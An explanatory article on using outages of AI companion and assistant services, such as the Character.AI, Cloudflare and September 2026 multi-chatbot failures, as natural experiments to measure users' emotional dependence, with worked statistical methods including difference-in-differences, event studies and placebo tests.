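# Using service outages to measure dependence on AI companions

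## What losing access can reveal about dependence

An AI companion is a chatbot that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support, whether or not its maker sells it for that purpose. Some come from dedicated services such as Replika, which gives each user a continuing partner or friend, and Character.AI, which lets users create characters and talk with them. Others are general assistants, such as ChatGPT, that have acquired a name and a familiar manner over months of conversation. BMJ Group's *Experts warn of a generation learning to form emotional bonds* cites a study in which a third of teenagers used AI companions for social interaction, and one in ten found the conversations more satisfying than those with people. How many such users depend on their chatbot is an open question, and one way to study it is to look at what happens when the chatbot stops working.

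On the morning of 28 October 2026, Character.AI stopped loading for users in Britain, Australia, Indonesia and several other countries. International Business Times' *Is Character.AI Down?* (2026) reported that the monitoring service StatusGator put the start of the trouble at about 7:40 a.m. New York time. Users described login loops, slow replies and characters that failed to appear. The company had still not acknowledged any problem that morning. It had filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy protection on 12 October, and Disney was the lead bidder for a licence to some of its intellectual property.

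During an outage, a users' forum might contain complaints, jokes, and a few posts that read like panic. The panic isn't necessarily withdrawal. Much the same post could come from a subscriber who had just paid for the month, a writer halfway through a scene, or someone who believed that her closest confidant had gone for good in a bankruptcy sale. Most of the difficulty of using outages to study dependence is in telling these people apart.

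### Why surveys and usage logs leave the question open

Asking people about their dependence is easier than waiting for an outage, but people often describe their own use inaccurately. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions* (2026) cites a study by Zhang (2025) that compared students' conversation logs with their own accounts. In the logs, 92.9 percent showed companionship-style behaviour, but only 11.8 percent said that they used AI for companionship. Questions about dependence are even harder to answer, because respondents have to report or imagine life without something that is nearly always available.

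Logs don't rely on people's memory, but they record only minutes and messages. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* notes that in research on companionship in later life, the same number of minutes can go with casual enjoyment, occasional reassurance, or a central role in how someone manages their emotions. Heavy users also differ from light ones before they open the app. In a survey of 277 active companion users, Ciriello, Gal and Turel (2026) found that loneliness predicted intimacy with the companion, to a degree that varied with age and with how secure people felt in close relationships. If lonely people seek out companions, heavy use and low mood will go together even where the chatbot has no effect on mood. Random assignment does not automatically solve this problem, because participants may still decide how much to use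 the chatbot, as they did in a four-week trial of 981 people that included a measure of emotional dependence.

### What counts as dependence

A person depends on a service when they not only value it but also function or feel worse without it and find it hard to do without. Four other states look like dependence to an observer, and each has borderline cases that are hard to classify.

Attachment is an emotional bond with a particular companion. People understandably confuse it with dependence because the classical theory of attachment lists distress at separation among the signs of a bond. *Human-AI attachment*, a review of how researchers apply that theory to chatbots, gives the other signs: a person seeks the attachment figure when upset, finds comfort there, and explores the world more confidently because of it. Sadness during an outage is therefore one sign of attachment, but it doesn't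 by itself show dependence. In *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, Lakhan (2026) describes a hypothetical borderline case of attachment without dependence, in which a person feels close to a companion, prefers its familiar voice and grieves when the company changes it, but can put the app down and get on with the day. Lakhan contrasts this with a person who keeps chatting at the expense of goals they care about, loses sleep over a long period, or becomes markedly distressed when trying to pause. This second person may be dependent, though Lakhan would still look for other explanations first.

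Practical reliance is harder to exclude, because it fits the wording of the definition. For example, a man who lost much of his speech in a stroke might use ChatGPT to help him write to his family. He would function worse in an outage and could not easily do without the service, yet he might feel nothing for the chatbot. Another tool that worked equally well would solve his problem. But Lakhan argues that when a person relies on the relationship, an equally capable replacement may not reduce the sense of loss.

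Habit means that using something makes a person want to use it again. A woman who has opened the app at eleven every night for a year will probably try to open it during an outage, perhaps several times, and feel restless. If she then reads for half an hour and sleeps as well as ever, she has little more than a habit, but habit alone would not explain her lying awake until the service returned.

Users may also miss a companion simply because they enjoy it. Someone who spends three hours a day on role-play and calls it the best part of the day will mind an outage, much as a football supporter minds a postponed match. The hours are weak evidence of dependence, even though they make this person look like the most dependent user in the sample. Trouble filling the evening some other way, or a decline in mood that goes beyond disappointment, would be stronger evidence.

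### The dispute over addiction

How often companion users cross these lines is disputed, and the most recent assessment is sceptical. A critical review of 12 studies, published in 2026 in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, found that people can form personally meaningful connections with robots and chatbots, but that the evidence falls short of showing true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction (Dolan, 2026, *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*). The review instead describes a wide spectrum of involvement. Its conclusion covers only what the 12 studies demonstrated, so some users could still be badly dependent in ways that nobody has yet measured properly.

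Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, had raised a similar objection to the idea of "ChatGPT addiction". They counted at least four scales for it, all modelled on the criteria for substance use disorders, and pointed to earlier moral panics over new technology. They argue that calling a behaviour addictive requires convincing evidence of negative consequences and impaired control, among other things, and that intensive use is not such evidence.

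Those who do speak of dependence begin with the product's features. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, which treats chatbot use as a possible setting for behavioural addiction, points to conversation that is coherent, takes little effort and gives a sustained impression of being understood. For vulnerable users, this may make the chatbot more important and change what they expect of other people. The Harvard researcher Julian De Freitas calls companions "hyper attachment objects" because they are available at once, affirm steadily and carry little risk of rejection. In one study, according to a Harvard summary of his work, Replika users rated their relationship with their companion as closer than any human relationship except one with a family member. Lakhan cites a Generative AI Dependency Scale that Goh and colleagues developed with 1,333 participants, whose answers grouped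 into preoccupation, negative consequences and withdrawal. Courts have also begun to address addictive design before psychiatrists have settled the question of addiction. In March 2026, a landmark decision held Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive social media platforms, according to Brookings (2026).

Sceptics of the word "addiction" have the better case for now. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, which surveys the definitions in use, notes that no official diagnosis of addiction to social chatbots exists. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* adds that some home-made scales of "AI dependence" may confound emotional and functional dependence, which would put the stroke patient and the sleepless user in the same group. Even *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a review of people whose companions changed or vanished, acknowledges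 that the evidence does not establish a clinical disorder.

Dependence in the plainer sense means feeling worse without something and struggling to do without it. The concept is less of a problem here than the evidence, which usually comes from questionnaires. In *Digital Addiction*, for instance, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) asked people how often in the past three weeks they had felt anxious when they did not have their phone. Someone who always has their phone can only guess. After an outage, people can instead report how they felt when they actually lost access.

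### Four ways to lose access

Distress at losing access to an AI companion means something different depending on whether the cause was an outage, a disruption, a legal ban or an agreement to abstain.

An outage is a temporary, unplanned loss of access to a service. A disruption is a lasting change that the provider makes, such as a shutdown, a removed feature or a replaced model. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes users who grieved after a personality update, and many Replika users were distressed when the company removed erotic role-play in 2023. In both cases the service kept running but the familiar partner was gone, so such events test the bond with a persona more than the need for a service. Grief over a permanent loss is also reasonable, and it would be odd to count it as a symptom without further evidence.

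A legal ban or lesser restriction takes access away from everyone in a country or age group. China is already restricting AI companions, as TechRadar's *‘No wonder people are turning to it’* reports. Laws usually come with notice, which gives users time to say goodbye, save their conversations or find a way around the law. Lawmakers also tend to act when public worry about use is high, so the timing of a ban is not quite random.

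In an abstention experiment, the researcher asks or pays people to stop using their companion for a set time and can choose at random who stops. This gives far better control over the comparison than an outage does. But only volunteers take part, and people who are terrified of losing a companion are unlikely to sign up. Participants also know when the abstinence will end, and any payment makes it easier to bear.

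An outage that is sudden, brief, shared, and unrelated to how users are doing can show the effect of losing access more clearly than an ordinary gap in use. A man who doesn't open the app for three days may have been ill or met someone, and that change in his life would explain both the gap and his mood. A server fault cuts users off at the same time, however they are feeling. They can't prepare because it comes without warning, and little else in their lives has time to change because it is short. When thousands of people lose access together, their private reasons for feeling good or bad that day should roughly average out.

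Real outages meet these conditions unevenly. The monitoring service IsDown counted 73 Character.AI incidents in the 90 days before the October failure, with a median length of 23 minutes, according to International Business Times. At that rate, a regular user encounters a fault every day or two and has presumably learned to wait, while a light user never notices most of them. Longer failures should be more informative. IsDown's *Outage in Character AI* (2025) logged one of about three hours on 23 December 2025, and IsDown recorded another of about four hours in April of that year. In both, user reports began within two minutes of the company's notice, so the start is easy to date. The cause is harder to establish. If the service failed in December because unusually many people logged on two days before Christmas, the outage was related to how its users were feeling.

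### Rival explanations of distress

Withdrawal distress is distress caused by losing access to something a person depends on. Researchers studying dependence are looking for this kind of distress, but people can write the same words on a forum for at least four other reasons.

The simplest explanation for distress during an outage is ordinary frustration with an app that will not load, and Lakhan warns that brief frustration is not evidence of a disordered bond. A less obvious explanation is fear that the company has deleted the companion. Character.AI's users had reason to fear this in October 2026, because the firm was selling its assets and had not confirmed a fault. One of the reported errors was also that characters did not appear, which is what users would see if the characters had been deleted.

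Interrupted work matters most for general assistants, where the same person may use one chatbot for both spreadsheets and comfort. The last candidate is anger over a paid service, which can exist before an outage. 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’: Character.AI Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like* describes users protesting angrily on Reddit about advertisements, usage limits and guardrails while the app was working. A researcher who counted angry posts during an outage of that service would need to know how many there were the week before.

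Four observations help distinguish between the explanations: whether heavier users react more strongly, whether substitutes ease the distress, how the distress develops over time, and what people do once the service is back. The entries below are predictions based on what each explanation means, not findings.

| Explanation | Who reacts most | Does a substitute help? | Time course | Use after restoration |
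|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal distress | Heavy users, above all those who rely on the companion to manage their feelings | A different chatbot helps little | Builds over hours, worst at the usual time of use | Immediate return, perhaps with extra use at first |
| Ordinary frustration | Whoever tries to log in most often | Almost any pastime helps | Peaks at the first failed attempts, then fades | Back to normal |
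| Fear of deletion | People with a long shared history, whatever their daily minutes | No | Drops sharply once the company confirms that nothing is lost | Checking the companion's memory, saving old chats |
| Interrupted work | People with a task or deadline in hand | Another assistant solves the problem | Follows working hours | A burst of postponed tasks, then normal |
| Anger over a paid service | Subscribers more than free users | Only partly, since the bill remains | Can outlast the outage | Complaints, refund requests, cancellations |

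A stronger reaction in heavier users is the weakest of the four kinds of evidence, because nearly every explanation in the table would make reactions increase at least somewhat with use. Heavy users open the app more often, so they are more likely to encounter the outage. They are also more likely to have paid and to have more history to lose.

Failure to find a substitute separates the explanations better, provided that substitutes exist. *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok Are Down for Thousands of Users* (Miller, 2026) reported that three major assistants failed at once on 3 September 2026, when substitutes were largely unavailable. On such a day, a person who only needed help with a report would have looked as stranded as someone missing a confidant. Fear of deletion can be identified by when the distress ends. If distress drops sharply within minutes of a notice that all characters are safe,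 while the app is still down, then most of it was fear, because a person in withdrawal still has no companion to talk to. A user can be frightened, have lost money and be dependent at the same time.

### Why use after restoration matters

Logs of what people do when the service returns have a major advantage over what people write while it is down, because the logs do not depend on anyone's choice of words. Interpreting them requires an account of how use today affects use tomorrow. Allcott and colleagues provide one, defining addiction as habit formation combined with self-control problems. Unlike clinical definitions, theirs does not require harm.

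Let $x_t$ be the amount of use in period $t$, and let $s_t$ be a "habit stock" that past use has built up. The stock evolves as

$$s_{t+1} = \rho\,(s_t + x_t), \qquad 0 \le \rho < 1,$$

so each period's use adds to it and a share of the total then fades. Use is more attractive when the stock is high. At the moment of choice there is also a temptation $\gamma$, an extra pull that the person would not have endorsed in advance. For someone who pays no attention to tomorrow's habit, the model reduces to a simple rule:

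$$x_t = a\,(v + \gamma) + b\,s_t.$$

Here $v$ is how much the person values the service for itself, minus its price; $a$ converts value into minutes; and $b$ is how strongly habit raises use.

An outage forces use, $x_t$, to zero. If normal use is $\bar{x}$, this lowers the next period's habit stock by $\rho\bar{x}$ and use in that period by $b\rho\bar{x}$. The shortfall then shrinks by a factor of $\rho(1+b)$ each period. Use returns to normal immediately if there is no habit ($b = 0$), but stays low for some time if the habit is strong.

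The economists tested this with about 2,000 American adults, using payments rather than an outage. For three weeks, a randomly chosen group could earn $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent. It was still 19 minutes a day lower than the control group's in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. Putting those numbers into the simple rule gives $b\rho = 19/56 \approx 0.34$ and $\rho(1+b) = 12/19 \approx 0.63$, so $\rho \approx 0.29$ and $b \approx 1.2$. The assumption that people ignore tomorrow's habit is also close to correct. Participants knew about the payments three weeks ahead, but their advance response was only 12 percent of what the model predicts for people who take full account of habit.

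So habit predicts lower use after an outage. This model doesn't account for the surge that withdrawal or a backlog of work might cause. The two effects can occur together and cancel out, so unchanged use in the logs is weak evidence that the outage had no effect.

Value and temptation enter the equation only as a sum, $v + \gamma$, so someone who loves the app and someone who cannot resist it return to it in the same way after an outage. Separating the two requires other evidence. Allcott and colleagues offered part of their sample a tool for setting daily time limits on their own apps, with no reward for using it. Seventy-eight percent set binding limits, and the group's use of the six apps fell by 22 minutes a day. These limits are evidence of temptation because people who merely enjoy an app have no reason to ration it. After allowing for the way habit amplifies temptation, the economists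 estimated that self-control problems accounted for 31 percent of use. For companions, the nearest equivalent would be to check whether the users who were most upset by an outage had earlier tried to cut down.

Another obstacle is that an outage would have only a small effect on later use. Someone who uses a companion for an hour a day and loses access for one whole day loses about three minutes a day, averaged over three weeks. If companion use were as persistent as social media use, which is a guess, that person would use the companion about one minute less per day over the next three weeks. The effect of a 23-minute outage on habit would not be visible in the logs, and detecting the effect of even the four-hour outage of April 2025 would require a very large sample.

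## How to estimate the effect of an outage

Even a four-hour outage leaves almost no trace in later usage logs, so researchers have to look mainly at the hours when the service is down. A companion forum has some distressed posts on any evening, so counting the posts made during an outage is not enough to measure its effect. The effect is the difference between how people felt or behaved without access and how they would have felt or behaved in the same hours if the service had been working. Researchers can't observe the second situation, called the counterfactual, so they have to estimate it. An outage helps because it is a natural experiment, meaning an event outside the researcher's control that changes people's access almost as if by chance.

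The researcher first dates the outage and chooses an outcome, then estimates what that outcome would have been without the outage (the counterfactual) and subtracts the estimate from the observed value. Finally, the researcher judges how often a difference of that size appears when no service has failed. It is best to choose the outcome before looking at the data, because a forum offers dozens of possible outcomes and anyone who tries them all will find one that changed. Minutes spent in the app are not a useful outcome, because they fall to zero in an outage regardless of how users feel. A more suitable outcome is the distress share, which is the percentage of posts in a given period that an affect classifier (a program that labels text by emotion) marks as distressed.

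### Estimating the counterfactual

A researcher who has data only from the affected forum can project its earlier trend forward and measure how far the real figures depart from it. This is an interrupted time series:

$$Y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 t + \beta_2 D_t + \beta_3 (t - t_0) D_t + \varepsilon_t$$

$Y_t$ is the distress share in hour $t$, and $t_0$ is when the outage begins. $D_t$ is 0 before the outage and 1 during it, and the data end when service returns. $\beta_0$ is the starting level, $\beta_1$ is the hourly trend before the outage, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the variation the model doesn't explain. $\beta_2$ is the immediate jump in level when the outage begins, and $\beta_3$ is the change in the hourly trend. After $h$ hours without service, the estimated effect is $\beta_2 + \beta_3 h$.

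The slope matters for the study of dependence. Suppose that in one two-hour outage the distress share jumps by 4 points and then falls by 1.5 points an hour, while in another it jumps by half a point and then climbs by 2 points an hour. The average effect is 2.5 points in both, but the first pattern fits ordinary frustration, and the second looks more like withdrawal distress.

This method assumes that the earlier trend would have continued. Over a few hours that is often false, because people write differently at four in the afternoon than at midnight. *Unexpected Event during Surveys Design* (Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández) lists seasonal patterns, correlation between neighbouring periods and other influences that change over time as core difficulties of interrupted time series. A researcher can account for the daily rhythm by adding the forum's usual level for each hour of the week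 to the model. Correlation between neighbouring hours calls for wider margins of error. Other influences, such as bad news that upsets everyone online, require a second group of people for comparison.

Difference-in-differences uses such a group. It takes the change in the affected forum and subtracts the change over the same hours in a forum whose members kept their service:

$$\hat\delta = (\bar Y_{A,1} - \bar Y_{A,0}) - (\bar Y_{C,1} - \bar Y_{C,0})$$

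Here $\hat\delta$ is the estimated effect, and each $\bar Y$ is an average distress share. $A$ stands for the affected forum and $C$ for the comparison forum, while 0 means before the outage and 1 means during it. The two forums can have quite different levels of distress, but the method assumes that their distress shares would have changed by the same number of percentage points without the outage. Economists call this the parallel trends assumption.

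*Competitive Versus Complementary Effects in Online Social Networks and News Consumption* (Sismeiro and Mahmood, 2017) compares hourly traffic to a large news website around a four-hour Facebook outage in October 2013 with the same data from four e-commerce sites and two technology blogs. Traffic to the news site fell. If this had happened because people were online less that morning, traffic to the shops and blogs should have fallen too, but it did not. Traffic to the news site was still low a day later, so the day after an outage is a poor baseline for any such study.

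With hourly data from several forums, the researcher can make this comparison separately for every hour around the outage. The result is an event study:

$$Y_{gt} = \alpha_g + \lambda_t + \sum_{k \neq -1} \beta_k \, A_g \, \mathbf{1}[t - t_0 = k] + \varepsilon_{gt}$$

$Y_{gt}$ is the distress share of forum $g$ in hour $t$. The term $\alpha_g$ is the forum's usual level, and $\lambda_t$ captures changes shared by all forums in that hour. $A_g$ is 1 for an affected forum and 0 for a comparison forum. The bracketed expression is 1 when hour $t$ is $k$ hours after the outage starts, with negative $k$ meaning hours before it, and $\varepsilon_{gt}$ is again noise. The sum leaves out $k = -1$, so the last hour before the outage is the reference point. Each $\beta_k$ is the gap between affected and comparison forums in hour $k$, relative to the gap in that last hour. If the service was already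 slow by then, an earlier hour is a better reference.

An event study also assumes parallel trends, but it allows a partial check of that assumption. The coefficients for the hours before the outage should all be close to zero, because users cannot react to a server fault before it happens. A similar check failed in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*, a 2025 study that compared occupations with high and low exposure to language models before and after the release of ChatGPT. It found that unemployment rose by 1.2 percentage points more in the highly exposed occupations. But the two groups had already been diverging before the release, so the study concludes that the effect is unlikely to be causal.

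### A worked example

Suppose that a companion service fails for two hours one evening. The distress share in its users' forum rises from 10.0 percent before the outage to 13.0 percent during it. In a comparison forum, for a companion that kept working, the share rises from 6.0 to 6.5 percent. Then

$$\hat\delta = (13.0 - 10.0) - (6.5 - 6.0) = 3.0 - 0.5 = 2.5 \text{ percentage points.}$$

The half-point rise in the comparison forum represents whatever made that evening slightly worse for everyone. Subtracting it assumes that the affected forum would also have risen by half a point without the outage. One could equally assume that both forums would have risen by the same proportion, which makes the counterfactual $10.0 \times 6.5/6.0 \approx 10.8$ percent and the effect about 2.2 points. These four numbers aren't enough to determine which assumption is right, but a long record of ordinary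 evenings could be.

That record is also the best guide to whether 2.5 points is a lot. In a placebo test, the researcher runs the same calculation on dates or groups where no effect should appear. Suppose the researcher picks 200 two-hour windows without an outage, and in 14 of them the affected forum pulls ahead of the comparison forum by 2.5 points or more. The p-value, which is the chance of a result at least this large if the outage did nothing, is

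$$p = \frac{14 + 1}{200 + 1} = \frac{15}{201} \approx 0.075.$$

The extra 1 in each place counts the real outage as one of the windows, because if it had no effect, it was just another evening. A p-value of 0.075 is above the conventional 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The outage may well have upset people, but gaps this large occur on about one in thirteen ordinary evenings.

Good placebo windows are hard to find. Collecting 200 windows from the same hours of the same weekday would take 200 weeks of data, or nearly four years, and the forum and the chatbot would both change a great deal in that time. Using the same hours on any weekday cuts this to 40 weeks. For a service that fails as often as Character.AI, many placebo windows would also contain small outages. If those outages upset people too, the placebo gaps will be too large and the test will miss some real effects.

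### Why daily data hide short outages

Many studies of forums add up posts by the day. If posting is even through the day, a two-hour outage covers one twelfth of the day's posts, so the effect on the daily figure is only

$$2.5 \times \frac{2}{24} \approx 0.2 \text{ percentage points.}$$

Daily figures are also less noisy, but not by enough to make up for the loss. Suppose the forum receives 100 posts an hour, of which 10 percent are usually distressed. Chance alone typically moves the share by about 2.1 points in a two-hour window ($\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9/200}$) and by 0.6 points over a whole day. The effect is slightly larger than the noise in the two-hour data, but only a third of the noise in the daily data.

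People may post more when they cannot get into the app. If posting tripled during the outage, those two hours would account for 21 percent of the day's posts, and the daily effect would be about 0.5 points. That would make the outage easier to detect, but some of the rise could come from a change in who is posting.

### How reliable are the records of outages?

Estimating the effect of an outage depends on knowing when the service was down and for whom. Researchers can get this information from the company's status page, users' complaints or network measurements, but these sources often conflict.

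Status pages are the easiest source to use because they give start and end times, and often a cause. Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025) studied failures of services from OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI in *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*. The records in the accompanying public dataset, *LLM Service Outages and Incident Reports* (2024), come from the three companies' status pages and run to the end of August 2024. The dataset gives researchers a starting list of outages for at least one companion service, Character.AI.

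Companies decide what goes on their status pages. IsDown's *AI Systems Status Report* (2026) warns that each provider has its own rules for reporting incidents, so a provider with a longer list may only be more open. During the Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025, Tom's Guide (2025) noticed that the doorbell company Ring was still showing no incidents while complaints about it were rising sharply. Published start times can also be later than the actual ones. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* reports that on 3 September 2026 OpenAI logged an incident at 14:58 UTC but dated the underlying error to about 14:43. OpenAI also publishes its availability as an aggregate across subscription tiers, models and types of error, so when its status page shows a partial outage, the service may have been entirely down for one user and normal for another.

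User reports can reveal faults that a company has not admitted. The best-known collector of these reports is Downdetector, owned by the measurement company Ookla. According to ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*, Ookla analysed 3.7 million American reports about AI and cloud services from January 2025 to mid-April 2026. It counted "high-signal" disruption days, when a service received more than ten times its median daily number of reports. Across ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot, the count rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026.

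Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, Gemini for seven, Copilot for three and ChatGPT for two. These counts don't show that Claude's outages affected more people than ChatGPT's, because a service with a low median needs few reports to reach ten times that number, and Claude had drawn almost none in early 2025. ChatGPT's monthly median was between about 1,200 and 2,200 reports a day at the two ends of the period, so a day needed well over 10,000 reports to count. ChatGPT also had the largest single spike, roughly 68,000 reports on 2 December 2025. Part of the increase from 6 to 51 probably reflects growth in AI's audience, but serious disruptions almost certainly became more common.

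User reports have another weakness that matters more in a study of distress. They measure how many people were annoyed enough to complain, which is very close to the outcome under study. A researcher who uses them to choose outages will tend to choose the ones that upset people most, and so overestimate how upsetting outages usually are. Using complaints to date the start of an outage causes a similar bias, because the study window then starts when people are already upset enough to complain.

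Network measurements don't depend on what users or companies choose to report. Monitoring firms collect them by sending automated requests to a service and recording the responses. When the infrastructure company Cloudflare failed on 18 November 2025, ThousandEyes (2025) saw servers returning errors from about 11:30 UTC, which ruled out a loss of connection between users and the sites. But these tests would probably miss a fault where a companion loads normally but can't retrieve its user's name.

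The same outage shows that a start time can be uncertain even when the company is frank about it. In *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, the company's chief executive, Matthew Prince (2025), puts the first significant failures at 11:20 UTC in his opening paragraph and the first errors on customers' traffic at 11:28 in his timeline. The network then repeatedly recovered and failed again, because a process that ran every five minutes sometimes produced a good file and sometimes a bad one. Most traffic was flowing by 14:30, but errors continued until 17:06. Cloudflare's status page also went down, by coincidence. Downdetector went down too, and its disruption lasted more than 22 hours according to Pingoru's *Ookla incident* (2025).

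Errors in the recorded time of an outage usually make its effect look smaller. If a researcher records the start of a two-hour outage 15 minutes late, a two-hour window will include 15 minutes of restored service, and a steady effect of 2.5 points will look like 2.2. The simplest remedy is to repeat the analysis with the earliest and latest plausible times, and again without the minutes in doubt. If the conclusion changes, the outage's timing is too uncertain to support it.

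Partial outages dilute the effect in the same way. Suppose only 40 percent of the people posting in the forum lost access and the others felt no different. An average effect of 2.5 points would then mean $2.5/0.4 = 6.25$ points among those who were cut off. The assumption about the others is risky, though, because reading that the service is failing may alarm people who still have access.

### When the timing of an outage is not random

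The first step, as with Character.AI's failure just before Christmas 2025, is to rule out that heavy demand brought the service down, since users' mood may then have helped to cause the outage. The company's explanation often shows whether demand was the cause. Prince traces the Cloudflare outage to a change in database permissions that doubled the size of a file and pushed it past a limit in the software, which had nothing to do with anyone's mood. A researcher should analyse outages due to overload separately or leave them out. If the cause is unknown, rising traffic or distress in the hours before the failure is a warning sign. A researcher can also compare the outage with equally busy evenings when the service kept working.

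*Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025), a study of failure records from web, cloud and gaming services, found that failures were more common at some hours of the week than at others. It attributes the pattern to new software releases, on the grounds that hardware and users don't change from one day to the next. That argument seems weak for users, who are surely more active at some hours than others. But if releases are the cause, outages will cluster in the working hours of engineers on the American west coast, which are evening hours in Europe. Comparing each outage with the same hours on other days controls for the pattern whichever explanation is correct.

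Model releases are harder to account for because a new model may both overload the servers and change the personality of someone's companion. ICT Business reports that Claude's disruptions in early 2026 clustered around surges in demand and the launch of new models. A user who writes on the evening of a launch that her friend has gone could be reacting to either the outage or the new model. Researchers can check the company's release notes and exclude outages within a few days of a launch. They can also run the same analysis on launches without outages. If distress rises just as much after those, the outage was not the main cause. Distress that persists long after the service is back also points to the new model.

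Reactions to an outage, such as an official apology, a wave of jokes or a rumour that the company has collapsed, may change how people feel within minutes. Muñoz and colleagues call these collateral events and advise treating the estimate as the joint effect of the outage and the reactions to it. This joint estimate is fine for some purposes, since real outages come with rumours, but it may not apply to an outage that the company explains at once.

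An outage can also affect the comparison group, because people who lose one chatbot may go to another. In the worked example, suppose that half of the 0.5-point rise in the comparison forum came from upset newcomers whose own companion was down. The true background change would then be 0.25 points, and the effect would be 2.75 points instead of 2.5. Cheerful newcomers would instead make the estimate too high. Researchers can check for this problem by counting first-time posters in the comparison forum and by repeating the analysis with only established members. It also helps to include at least one comparison forum unrelated to chatbots, such as one about gardening, because people whose companion is down won't go there for a replacement.

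Users displaced by an outage may overload the service they move to. Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* describes a morning in June 2024 when ChatGPT was down for nearly three hours and both Claude and the search chatbot Perplexity had shorter problems. Displaced users could have caused those shorter problems, but the timing could also be a coincidence. If displaced ChatGPT users did overload Claude, Claude's users were a poor comparison group for ChatGPT's, because the ChatGPT outage disrupted their service too.

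### Three joint failures

Large infrastructure failures appeal to researchers because their causes are technical and well documented. But they also take down many services at once, sometimes including the forum where researchers planned to measure distress.

A single outage can disrupt both chatbots and the sites researchers use to study their users. On 20 October 2025, a faulty software update disabled a database service at Amazon Web Services, which hosts much of the internet. Michigan Public's *Outage at Amazon Web Services disrupts websites across the internet* (2025) lists ChatGPT and Perplexity among the chatbots with problems, and Reddit among the sites that acknowledged trouble. SiliconANGLE's *Hours-long AWS outage takes numerous services offline* (2025) adds Snapchat to the services that users lost from about midnight Pacific time. A Reddit study of this outage would therefore be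 missing posts from the hours of interest, and the people who did manage to post might be unusual, so surveys or phone data would be safer.

The Cloudflare outage a month later is more promising because Character.AI, a dedicated companion service, failed for a reason unrelated to its users, while at least some of the places where they might complain were apparently working. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Cloudflare outage impacts X, ChatGPT, Spotify, and other websites* (2025) reproduced a Downdetector list of 22 affected sites, which included ChatGPT, Claude, Character.AI and X but not Reddit. PC Gamer's *Cloudflare goes down, but a fix is in* reported that the social network Bluesky was still live.

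The Cloudflare outage that took down Character.AI also took down other services, including Spotify and Archive of Our Own, a fan fiction library where someone missing a role-play might otherwise have gone. A simple before-and-after comparison of Character.AI users would attribute the effects of all these losses to the loss of the companion. The best comparison group would be users of a companion that did not rely on Cloudflare, because they lost the same music and fan fiction but could still talk to their chatbot.

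ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all went down on the morning of 3 September 2026, which Walker (2026) called unusual in *Widespread AI outage underway*. Claude's errors began at about 13:23 UTC and Grok's at about 13:30, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*. ChatGPT followed at about 14:43. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) attributes the outages to an infrastructure problem at Anthropic, a routing error at OpenAI, and an outage at a computing centre in Memphis for Grok's owner, SpaceXAI. Nobody has confirmed a common cause. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* notes that Anthropic rents computing power from SpaceX, which would connect two of the three. It also reports that some people on X suspected displaced users of overwhelming ChatGPT, a theory that OpenAI's account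 of a routing error doesn't support.

How long all three services were down depends on how an outage is defined. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, aligned the companies' incident records and got 93 minutes, which matches the time from ChatGPT's failure at 14:43 to Claude's recovery at 16:16. But OpenAI fixed the routing error after 34 minutes and then reported more errors. Someone who logged in between the fix and the later errors would not have experienced a continuous 93-minute outage.

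It is unclear whether Gemini was working normally that morning. Info-Tech Research Group cites a sharp rise in complaints about Gemini, and failures in other companies' software that relies on it, between about 14:45 and 15:15 UTC, but Google's public record shows no incident. The complaints might have come from people confused about which chatbot was down, but the software failures suggest that Gemini did have a problem, at least for some users. Treating Gemini's users as unaffected would therefore be risky.

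The staggered start is useful for studying dependence because people who had lost Claude could still turn to ChatGPT for about 80 minutes, before many of them lost that too. If they missed Claude in particular, losing ChatGPT should have made little difference. A sudden rise in distress among Claude users at 14:43, when the ChatGPT outage began, would suggest that ChatGPT had been an adequate substitute. Amazon, Microsoft and Cloudflare reported no broad outage, so a general web failure did not affect the three forums. But most of the people posting were probably trying to work, so the researcher would first have to find those who used the chatbots for company.

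### Combining many outages

One outage can always coincide with something else, such as a football final or an election. Muñoz and colleagues recommend studying several events of the same kind, so that the peculiarities of each average out. If outage $j$ gives an estimate $\hat\tau_j$ with standard error $s_j$, which measures the noise in it, the usual way to combine them is a weighted average:

$$\hat\tau = \frac{\sum_j \hat\tau_j / s_j^2}{\sum_j 1 / s_j^2}.$$

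Combining estimates from several outages gives more weight to the precise ones, and averaging $n$ equally precise estimates reduces the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. In the earlier example of a forum with 100 posts an hour, a researcher who wanted an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 2.5 points at the 0.05 level would need about 6 two-hour outages with two-hour data, or about 68 with daily data. Both figures are optimistic because they assume that the counterfactual is known exactly and that posts are independent. People reply to each other, and a single panicked thread can account for most of an evening's posts.

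The formula also assumes that every outage has the same effect, which is unlikely if some last ten minutes and others four hours. A hierarchical model instead estimates the average effect and how much individual effects vary. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used one to study 19 lasting changes to companion services. The variation can be more interesting than the average. For example, if distress builds over time, longer outages should cause more of it per hour, and an outage at 11 p.m. should be worse than one at noon for people who talk to their companion before bed.

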